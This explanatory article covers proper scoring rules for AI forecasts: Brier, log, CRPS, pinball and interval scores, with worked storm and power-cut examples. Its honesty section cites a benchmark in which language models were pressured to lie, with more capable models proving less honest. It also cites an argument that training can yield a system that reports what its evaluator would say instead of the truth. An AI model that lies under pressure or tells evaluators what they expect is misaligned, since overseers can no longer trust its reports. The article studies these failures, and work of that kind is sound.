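# Scoring AI uncertainty reports across binary, numeric, interval and multidimensional questions

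## What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a function that turns a stated forecast and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists, economists and forecasting tournaments have long used scoring rules to judge human forecasters, and AI researchers now use them to test and train language models. Which rule applies depends on the form of the answer. Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system four things about an approaching storm: whether it will make landfall, how strong its peak wind will be, what range has a 90% chance of containing that wind speed, and what wind and rainfall to expect together. The answers are a probability, a numeric estimate, an interval and a joint prediction of two quantities. The theory is simplest for the yes-or-no question about landfall, and the rules for the other answers build on it.

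Let p be the probability of landfall that the system states, q the probability it believes, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the storm makes landfall and 0 otherwise. Scores here are losses, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of the field, uses the same convention. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards to maximise. Changing the sign converts one convention to the other, but a reader who overlooks the difference will rank forecasters in reverse order.

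A scoring rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes q, no other statement has a better expected score than q. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. The expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own belief. If a system believes landfall is 70% likely, the expected score for stating a probability p is 0.7 times the score p would get after a landfall plus 0.3 times the score it would get otherwise. The best p is the one with the lowest total.

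The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to report anything other than what they thought. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in 1956.

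### The Brier score, and two rules that fall short

For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − y)². A forecaster who believes q expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report p, and (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this result. It contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events regardless of how good its probabilities are.

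Because of the leftover term, part of any average score reflects how hard the questions were. Even when a system reports its actual credence, its expected loss under that credence is 0.21 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%.

Without the squaring, the score would be the absolute error |p − y|, which rewards a forecaster for rounding every belief to the nearest certainty. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. For a belief of 70%, the line is 0.7 − 0.4p, so reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, shows the same fault in a score where higher is better, equal to the probability placed on the correct answer. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who gives the true chance of about 17% averages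 0.72 points, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

Classification accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer rated likelier was right, neither rewards nor penalizes a system for reporting its true probability. A system that believes an answer is 70% likely expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether it states 51%, 70% or 100%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the stated probability falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on training fast decision-making models, describes accuracy as not a proper scoring rule. More precisely, it is proper but not strictly proper by Gneiting and Raftery's definition. Either way, accuracy can't be used to elicit a system's probability.

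### The log score and questions with several answers

The other standard choice is the log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln p after a landfall and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative below q, zero at q and positive above it, so the log score is strictly proper too.

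The expected losses below, for a system that believes landfall has a 70% chance, are own calculations from these formulas.

| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.304 | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 | infinite |

Both scores extend to questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose the city asks whether the storm will arrive as a tropical storm, a hurricane or a major hurricane, and the system states a probability for each. The multi-category Brier score codes the category that happened as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. Brier wrote his original formula this way. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. With two categories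 it is exactly twice the yes-or-no version, so two publications can report "Brier scores" that differ by a factor of two for the same forecasts.

The log score is still minus the logarithm of the probability given to the category that happened. It is therefore local, meaning that the probabilities given to the other categories don't affect it. Suppose the storm arrives as a hurricane, and two systems had each given that category 30%. One had split the rest 60% and 10% between the other two categories, and the other had given them 35% each. Both get a log score of 1.20, but their Brier scores are 0.86 and 0.74 (own calculation), because the Brier score penalizes a system more for concentrating the remaining probability on a single wrong answer. Whether that extra penalty is fair is a matter of taste. Neither score gives any credit for a near miss between neighbouring categories.

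### What a confident error costs

The Brier and log scores differ sharply in how they penalize confident errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that a system that says 99% and is wrong loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. Raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.02 to the Brier loss if the forecast is wrong. Under the log score, Metaculus points out, the same change adds 2.3 to the loss if the forecast is wrong and improves the score by 0.009 if it is right. The Brier loss on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit.

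Suppose the city evacuates whenever the stated probability of landfall exceeds a threshold c, which varies from city to city. A needless evacuation causes a loss of c, and failing to evacuate before a landfall causes a loss of 1 − c. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, describes the statistician Mark Schervish's result that, apart from technicalities, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted total of such losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights each by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%. Choosing the log score therefore puts a lot of weight on decisions that depend on the difference between very likely and almost certain.

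Infinite losses are awkward to average, so designers tend to cap them. Metaculus accepts probabilities on yes-or-no questions only between 0.1% and 99.9%. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language-model agents to forecast events, analyses a rule that instead accepts any report but treats a probability below 0.001 on the actual outcome as if it were 0.001. With this floor, the score is no longer strictly proper. A system whose actual estimate of the chance of a storm making landfall is 1 in 2,000 does best to report zero. If the storm makes landfall, the system suffers the same capped loss whether it said 0.05% or zero, and if it doesn't, zero scores slightly better. The gain is only about 0.0005 (own calculation), but the score no longer gives the system any reason to distinguish rare events from impossible ones. The Brier score needs no floor because its losses are always finite.

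### Honesty, calibration, accuracy and informativeness

A report is honest if it matches the forecaster's own belief and accurate if it is close to the facts, so a system can get a good Brier score without being honest, or be honest and score badly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately in language models. They first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie about a factual claim, then asked about the same claim without pressure to establish what the model believed. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The method assumes that a model has a stable belief to contradict, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what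 a model takes to be true.

Calibration and informativeness are both components of accuracy over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it rates at 70% come true. It is informative if its forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that do not. Waghmare and Ziegel give the relation for any proper score:

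average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Here, discrimination is the technical name for informativeness, and uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Suppose 30 of a season's 100 storms make landfall. One forecaster says 30% every time. A second distinguishes two kinds of storm, and says 60% for 40 storms, of which 24 make landfall, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 do. A third sorts the storms in the same way but says 90% and 2%. All figures in the table were calculated for this report, and the uncertainty term is 0.210 for all three forecasters.

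| Forecaster | Miscalibration (Brier) | Discrimination (Brier) | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| 90% or 2% | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.190 | 0.639 |

Calibration error alone makes a poor reward, because a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular storm. Brier illustrated this with ten real rain forecasts. It rained three times, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, which scores 0.42 on his 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19.

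The overconfident forecaster beats the base rate under the Brier score and loses to it under the log score. Both rules are strictly proper and rank the calibrated sorter first, but they rank imperfect forecasters differently, and more data will not remove the difference. The choice of rule also affects training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models on yes-or-no questions drawn from news events, varying only which of five strictly proper scores served as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score ended with the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score ended with the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Propriety determines where the optimum lies, but not what sort of errors a forecaster makes on the way there.

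The table does not include honesty because outcomes cannot reveal it. A forecaster who says 90% may believe 90%, or may believe 60% and exaggerate, and the score is the same in both cases. Under a strictly proper score, exaggerating worsens the score the forecaster should expect given its own beliefs. A sincere but overconfident forecaster therefore has no reason to change its report until its beliefs change. Real forecasters can be in this position. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more. A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but making those beliefs more accurate takes evidence, skill or further training.

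*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws a similar distinction for weather forecasts, separating a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's judgment, its match with what happened, and its value to the people who act on it. A sincere and accurate forecast may have very little value if the storm it predicts threatens nobody.

### The forecaster that the theory assumes

So far, we have assumed that forecasters care only about their expected score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, identifies this assumption as risk neutrality. A risk-averse forecaster has a reason to move its reports towards 50%, where the Brier loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Prizes can have the opposite effect. Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, which rewards very high totals disproportionately. It describes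 the scheme as "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

An AI system may also respond to an incentive in a way its developers did not intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every training label is right, the system can earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. These two policies diverge only later, on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training which does not favour one capable policy over another may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. They consider rewards for a single best answer, not probability scores, but we can infer from their argument that probability scores have the same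 weakness. The y in the Brier formula is whatever the person resolving the question writes down, so the score elicits a belief about that record, though for a storm's landfall the record almost always matches the fact.

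## Numeric claims and the CRPS

A storm's peak wind speed can take any value on a scale, so a full statement of belief about it is a whole distribution. One way to write that down is the cumulative distribution function F(z), the stated probability that the wind will peak at or below z. A system might say F(35) = 0.16, F(40) = 0.50 and F(45) = 0.84. Each of these answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the peak will be 35 metres per second or less, and so each has a Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, adds up the Brier scores for every threshold z:

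CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The function 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 when the threshold z is at or above the outcome y and 0 when it is below, so its graph is a single step at y. The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the stated curve and that step over all thresholds. It has the same unit as the quantity, here metres per second, so it is easy to interpret for one quantity but awkward to add across several.

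Propriety carries over from the yes-or-no case. A forecaster that believes K(z) and states F(z) expects a Brier loss of (F(z) − K(z))² + K(z)(1 − K(z)) at threshold z. *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) gives the total over all thresholds:

expected CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − K(z))² dz + ∫ K(z)(1 − K(z)) dz

The report has no effect on the second integral, and the first is zero only if the stated curve matches the believed one. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper, as long as the distributions have finite means.

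### Distance and spread

The same score has a form without any thresholds. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the stated distribution. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

The distance term, E|X − y|, is the average distance between a draw from the stated distribution and the outcome. The spread term, ½E|X − X′|, is half the average distance between two independent draws from that distribution. It is subtracted to give the forecaster credit for reporting uncertainty.

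This equals the integral because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them. A threshold z lies between X and y with probability F(z) if it is below the outcome and 1 − F(z) if it is above. It lies between X and X′ with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), because one draw has to fall on each side. Subtracting half of this second probability from the first leaves F − F(1 − F) = F² for each threshold below the outcome and (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)² for each one above. These are the Brier losses in the integral.

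Without the spread term, a forecaster would do best to state no spread. Its expected loss would be the average, over draws X from the stated distribution, of the expected error from naming X as a single guess. The median of the forecaster's belief minimizes that error, so putting all the stated probability there would minimize the average. The factor of one half is also needed, because if the formula subtracted the whole of E|X − X′|, a forecaster stating a normal distribution could lower its expected loss without limit by widening it.

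A yes-or-no question is a special case. Suppose the system gives landfall a probability p, with landfall coded as 1 and no landfall as 0, and the storm makes landfall. A draw differs from the outcome with probability 1 − p, so the distance term is 1 − p. Two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the spread term is half of that, p(1 − p). The score is (1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)², which is the Brier score. Without the spread term, the score would be the absolute error, 1 − p, which is not proper for probabilities.

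If the system names a single number x, every draw equals x, so the spread term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error |x − y|. Evaluators can therefore score single estimates and full distributions on the same scale. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores forecasting models on data released after the forecast, does this for methods that supply only a number. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so a system that states its mean instead will score slightly worse on skewed quantities such as rainfall.

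### Pinball loss and the quantile form

A system can also describe its belief by quantiles. The quantile Q(α) is the value that the quantity has probability α of not exceeding, so Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. The scoring function for one stated quantile q is the pinball loss:

L(q, y) = α(y − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is below

For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each metre per second of underestimation and 0.1 for each metre per second of overestimation. In general, raising q slightly reduces the loss by α per unit if the outcome lies above q and increases it by 1 − α per unit if the outcome lies below. For a forecaster with belief K, the expected loss therefore has slope K(q) − α, and it is lowest where K(q) = α, which is the α-quantile of the forecaster's belief.

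Doubling the pinball loss and integrating it over all levels α from 0 to 1 gives the CRPS again, a result that *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits to Laio and Tamea. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains the agreement with a double integral that can be evaluated in either order. The integral can be pictured on a graph of probability against wind speed, as the total weight of the region between the stated curve and the step at y. Each point at height α has a weight of 2α if it lies left of y and 2(1 − α) if it lies right. The weights in a vertical strip at threshold z add up to F(z)² left of y and (1 − F(z))² right of it, which is the Brier loss at z. A horizontal strip at height α runs between Q(α) and y, so its weights add up to twice the pinball loss at that level. Both sets of strips cover the same region, so integrating the Brier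 loss over z gives the same total as integrating twice the pinball loss over α.

The factor of two is easy to get wrong in practice, because some works, including *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), build it into their quantile score and others leave it outside.

### A normal forecast worked through

Suppose the system believes that the peak wind follows a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation σ = 5. If it reports this honestly, the outcome has, by its own lights, the same distribution as a draw X. The distance term then has expected value E|X − X′|, and subtracting the spread term leaves ½E|X − X′|. The difference between two independent draws is normal with standard deviation σ√2, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is s√(2/π). So

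expected CRPS = ½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ

For the storm this is 2.82 metres per second. Like the q(1 − q) term in the Brier score, it remains even for a perfect forecaster. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure the uncertainty that no better model could remove.

The table keeps the belief fixed and varies the standard deviation that the system states (own calculations, in metres per second).

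| Stated standard deviation | Distance term | Spread term | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just "40") | 3.99 | 0 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.56 | 3.50 |
| 2.5 | 4.46 | 1.41 | 3.05 |
| 5 (honest) | 5.64 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 8.92 | 5.64 | 3.28 |

A system that answers only "40" has an expected score 41% worse than if it stated its full belief, although it knows just as much. Language models had this handicap in *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested forecasts for simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. The specialised forecasting models gave nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The language models gave only a median, because their answers to prompts for many quantiles exceeded the output limit and broke the format. Claude Opus 4.8 still came first, cutting the quantile loss by 72.5% relative to a forecast that repeats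 the last value, compared with 64.5% for the best specialised model. On medians alone, the specialised model's figure fell to 58.4%, which widened the gap.

### Computing the score from samples

Language models seldom write out a distribution function. The simplest substitute is to put the same question to the model m times and treat the answers x₁, …, xₘ as draws. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the resulting formula:

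CRPS = (1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose three answers are 38, 41 and 45 and the wind peaks at 43. The distances to the outcome are 5, 2 and 2, which average 3. The distances between answers are 3, 4 and 7, and the double sum counts each of them twice, so the spread term is 28/18, or 1.56. The score is 3 − 1.56 = 1.44.

Small samples are common. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) drew ten continuations per series from versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also used ten, and found that three language models had a better CRPS than three time-series models, which could not read the accompanying text. Sampling settings also affect the score. The Llama runs used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens likelier, and drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.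 These settings make unlikely digits rarer or exclude them, so the score applies to a distribution that is probably narrower than the model's own.

The formula is also biased. The double sum includes each answer's distance to itself, which is zero, so it understates the average distance between draws by a factor of (m − 1)/m. For an honest normal forecast, this raises the expected score by 10% with ten samples and by 2% with fifty (own calculation). The effect on incentives is larger. With independent samples from a correctly centred normal distribution, the best standard deviation to sample from is 0.83σ with ten samples and 0.38σ with two, rather than the true σ. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods...* (Roberts, 2026) also describes how the uncorrected formula rewards overconfidence.

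Ferro and colleagues published a correction in 2008 that divides the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². In the three-answer example, this raises the spread term to 2.33 and lowers the score to 0.67. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses the corrected version for forecasts guided by a language model. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) recommends the correction if the samples represent an underlying distribution, but not if the samples are themselves the forecast. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, keeps the uncorrected version partly because users receive a finite set of forecasts rather than an infinite one.

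The correction is valid only if the samples are independent. Roberts examined a method that recalibrates a set of weather forecasts using their average, which makes the forecasts depend on one another. When the predictable part of the weather varies much more than the noise, his formulas imply that minimising the corrected score multiplies each forecast's distance from the average by 1.24 in a set of ten and by 2.4 in a set of three, even if the forecasts were already reliable (own calculation). The corrected score then improves while the forecasts get worse. The same problem could arise when a language model lists ten possible values in one reply, since each value can depend on the earlier ones. Ten separate replies to the same prompt avoid this.

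*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) points out another flaw in the corrected score. If all samples but one equal the outcome, the score is zero no matter what the last one is, so nine correct answers and one absurd answer would get a perfect score. *AIFS-CRPS* mixes in a small share of the uncorrected score to prevent this.

### Stated quantiles and the missing tails

If a system states quantiles, an evaluator can approximate the CRPS by doubling the pinball loss at each level and taking the average. The result depends on which levels are used. For the honest wind forecast, the nine levels from 10% to 90% give an expected score of 3.09, while the five levels 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% give 2.48 (own calculation). The exact expected CRPS is 2.82. Scores computed from different sets of levels are therefore not comparable, even if the systems hold the same belief. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular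 data, avoids some of this error by joining neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and integrating the pinball loss exactly along them.

No method of joining up quantiles can recover the distribution beyond the last one. *Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* (2026) reports this limitation for its own five-level grid, which describes the worst 20% of outcomes using only a single segment from 75% to 95% and a flat extension above it. The flat extension treats every value above the 95th percentile as equal to it. Two wind forecasts that agree at all nine levels up to 90% get the same score, even if one puts its 99th percentile at 52 metres per second and the other at 80.

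A finer grid would only partly help, because the CRPS gives little weight to tails. Suppose the system reports the top 5% of its believed distribution 20 metres per second too high. The stated and believed curves then differ by at most 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared, and the expected penalty is less than 0.05 metres per second on a total of 2.82 (own calculation). That top 5% may be the part that matters to a city deciding how high to build its sea wall. scoringrules describes an adjustment, the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap by a chosen weight at each threshold. An evaluator could, for example, count only thresholds above 50 metres per second. The score would still be proper, but it wouldn't measure how well the system forecasts ordinary winds.

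### Digit tokens and incomplete labels

A language model that writes numbers digit by digit has a probability distribution over them, and an evaluator with access to its token probabilities can read that distribution without sampling. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this exactly. The method writes all numbers at the same length, with the most significant digit first. The probability that a two-digit wind speed is at most 41 is the probability that the first digit is below 4, plus the probability that it is 4 multiplied by the probability that a 0 or 1 follows. One pass through the model gives all the digit probabilities needed for one threshold. Repeating this across thresholds gives the exact CRPS of the model's distribution on the chosen grid, with no finite-sample bias. A similar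 digit-by-digit search finds any quantile.

The main use that Yan and colleagues make of the method is to train on labels that give only partial information. A measurement rounded to 1.2 means a value between 1.15 and 1.25. A laboratory test may report only that a concentration exceeds the highest level tested, and a program stopped at a time limit reveals only that it would have taken longer. The last two are censored labels. The usual practice is to throw such labels away or replace each with a representative number. Yan and colleagues instead train the model to minimise

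−ln(total probability of all values compatible with the label)

For an exact label, this is the ordinary training loss of a language model. For the label "between 440 and 449", the loss trains the first two digits towards 44 and does not train the third.

The tests used small models from the Qwen family. In a simulation with a known true distribution, where only 10% of labels were exact, the method learned a distribution with 56% lower squared error than the one learned by discarding incomplete labels. Replacing incomplete labels with representative numbers did worse than discarding them. On measurements of how strongly drug candidates block a heart ion channel, where about 30% of the training labels were bounds, the method lowered the average log loss from 5.08 to 4.68. On the exact labels alone, however, its loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained only on exact labels (6.86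 against 6.79). A third test concerned the running time of computer code, where time limits hid 45% of the training outcomes. There the method lowered the CRPS on fully observed test cases by 6.8%.

The method assumes that, for a given input, every value compatible with a label was equally likely to produce that label. An engineer who stops programs early because they look slow would violate this assumption. The label would then carry information about the running time beyond the bound itself, and the training loss does not account for that information.

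### The log density score

The alternative to the CRPS for numeric claims is the log density score, −ln f(y), where f is the stated probability density, the slope of F. It is strictly proper, and for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s it equals

ln(s√(2π)) + (y − μ)²/(2s²)

The log density score's first drawback is that it needs a density. A single-number answer has none, and a set of samples has none until someone fits a curve to it. Jordan and colleagues warn that the usual smoothing methods are fragile when the outcome falls in the tails, since the score then depends heavily on how much smoothing the evaluator chose. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) computes the CRPS directly from its samples, but has to fit a normal curve to them for the log density score. If a model's answers cluster around two separate values, that score partly measures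 how badly a normal curve fits. Small samples also bias the two scores in opposite directions. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the log score favours too much spread when it is computed from a fitted normal curve without correction.

The score is infinite if the stated density at the outcome is zero, and it falls without limit as that density rises. Suppose a weather station reports wind speed in whole metres per second. A system could replace its smooth density with spikes 0.001 wide at the whole numbers, keeping the same probability around each. That would multiply its density at every possible outcome by 1,000 and lower its score by 6.9 on every question (own calculation), without improving its forecasts. Scoring the total probability of the rounding interval, as Yan and colleagues do in training, removes this loophole and keeps the score from falling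 below zero.

Like the log score for categories, the log density score is local. It depends only on the density at the outcome, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose the wind peaks at 46 and two systems each gave 46 a probability of 5%, but one put the other 95% on 45 and the other put it on 20. Using these whole-number probabilities, both get a log score of 3.00, while their CRPS values are 0.90 and 23.5 (own calculation). CRPS is clearly the more sensible score for wind speed. But if the quantity is a party's seat count and a majority depends on one seat, a near miss may be worth little. Some forecasters also favour local scores on principle. According to scoringrules, the log score is essentially the only proper score that is local.

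The log density score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the CRPS does. If the system from the earlier example believes the standard deviation is 5, halving the stated figure adds 0.23 to its expected CRPS and doubling it adds 0.46, so the CRPS treats the overconfident report as the smaller error. The log density score reverses that order, adding 0.81 for halving and 0.32 for doubling. If the system states a standard deviation of 1, its expected log score rises from 3.0 to 13.4, while its expected CRPS worsens by only about a quarter (own calculations). An evaluator worried about rare, extreme outcomes therefore has reason to prefer the log score wherever a trustworthy density is available. The CRPS is the safer choice when the evaluator has only ten samples from a model and no access to its token probabilities.

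The log score has a further advantage for training, because the log loss of a whole number is the sum of the log losses of its digits, so every digit receives a direct signal. Yan and colleagues compared the log loss and the CRPS as training losses on exact labels, estimating the CRPS from two randomly chosen thresholds per label. The model trained on the log loss had a test CRPS of 0.2165, better than the 0.2197 of the model trained on the CRPS itself. The difference is only 1.5% and comes from one simulated task, but it shows that the score used to judge a model need not be the best one to train it on.

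## Interval claims and what they leave ambiguous

The city may not want a full distribution of wind speeds. It may only want a range that has a 90% chance of containing the peak. The standard way to judge such an answer is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

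For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier 2/α is 20. Suppose the system states 40 to 60 metres per second and the wind peaks at 65. The range is 20 wide and misses by 5, so the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. A range of 30 to 70 would have contained the outcome and scored 40. If the wind had peaked at 55, the narrower range would have had the lower, and therefore better, score of 20, compared with 40 for the wider one.

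The interval score is a rescaled sum of two pinball losses, one for each end of the range. Treat l as a stated quantile at level α/2 and u as one at level 1 − α/2, and add their losses:

outcome inside the range: (α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)
outcome above the range: (α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

An outcome below the range works the same way. Multiplying the sum of the two pinball losses by 2/α gives the interval score. In the example, the losses are 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, so the score is 20 × 6 = 120. Forecasters minimize each expected pinball loss by reporting the quantile they actually believe, so the best 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their belief.

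The next table again uses the forecaster who believes that the peak wind is normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 5 (own calculations).

| Stated 90% range | Actual chance of containing the peak | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.9 to 44.1 (half the honest width) | 59% | 8.2 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| 31.8 to 48.2 (honest) | 90% | 16.4 | 4.2 | 20.6 |
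| 23.6 to 56.4 (double the honest width) | 99.9% | 32.9 | 0.0 | 32.9 |

Halving the range worsens the score about as much as doubling it. An evaluator who simply rewarded higher coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, would penalize only the halving.

Scores for ranges with different stated confidence levels are not comparable, because the same honest forecaster expects a score of 17.5 for an 80% range, 23.4 for a 95% range and 28.9 for a 99% range (own calculation).

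### Three kinds of interval

A summary of a belief is elicitable if some scoring function gives the truthful report a better expected score than any other report. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) applies this test to three kinds of interval.

The equal-tailed interval leaves the same probability on each side, so a 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It is elicitable because its ends are quantiles, and many scores can elicit it. An evaluator could weight the two pinball losses differently, or apply any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the ends and the outcome before computing the score. It is natural to require that shifting the interval and the outcome by the same distance leaves the score unchanged, and that the score treats misses above and below alike. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that these two conditions leave only Winkler's score,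 apart from rescaling and terms that the report cannot affect.

The modal interval is the interval of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the outcome. The city would ask for it by saying, "Name the range 10 metres per second wide that is most likely to contain the peak." This interval is elicitable too, and essentially the only scoring function that works gives a point for a hit and nothing for a miss. Since the question sets the width, the answer shows where the forecaster expects the outcome to fall but not how uncertain the forecaster is.

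The shortest interval is the narrowest range with at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Many people probably mean this when they ask for a 90% range, but it is not elicitable in general. Brehmer and Gneiting show why with an example from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash. Suppose the city asks how long a power cut will last. Under belief A, there is a 90% chance that the cut ends within the first day, spread evenly over that day. Under belief B, the 90% is spread evenly over the first two days. Under both, the remaining 10% is spread evenly between days 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 day under A and 0 to 2 days under B.

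If some score elicited the shortest interval, "0 to 1" would have the better expected score under A, and "0 to 2" would have it under B. For a forecaster who gives some probability to A and the rest to B, the expected score of each answer is a weighted average of its expected scores under A and B. As the weight on B increases, the advantage shifts steadily from "0 to 1" to "0 to 2", so the two answers must tie at some mixture. But if B has any weight, the first day contains less than 90% of the probability, so "0 to 2" is the only correct answer and should score strictly better, which contradicts the tie.

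Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to broad classes of beliefs, including beliefs about counts, such as the number of homes without power. They leave open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions. The question doesn't arise for symmetric beliefs with a single peak, because their shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same.

### One skewed belief, several 90% intervals

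The two intervals differ when a belief is skewed. Suppose the system's belief about the length of the power cut is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, so short cuts are most likely but there is a long tail. Each of the three ranges in the table has a 90% chance of containing the outcome under this distribution (own calculations, in hours).

| Report | Range | Width | Expected interval score |
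|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed interval | 0.5 to 30.0 | 29.4 | 39.7 |
| 3rd to 93rd percentile | 0.3 to 26.6 | 26.3 | 40.4 |
| Shortest interval | 0 to 23.0 | 23.0 | 43.0 |

All three are truthful answers to "give a 90% interval", but a system that gives the shortest one has an expected score 8% worse than the best. Accepting any range with 90% probability doesn't solve the problem, since Brehmer and Gneiting show that this request is not elicitable either. The simplest remedy is to ask explicitly for the 5th and 95th percentiles in the prompt.

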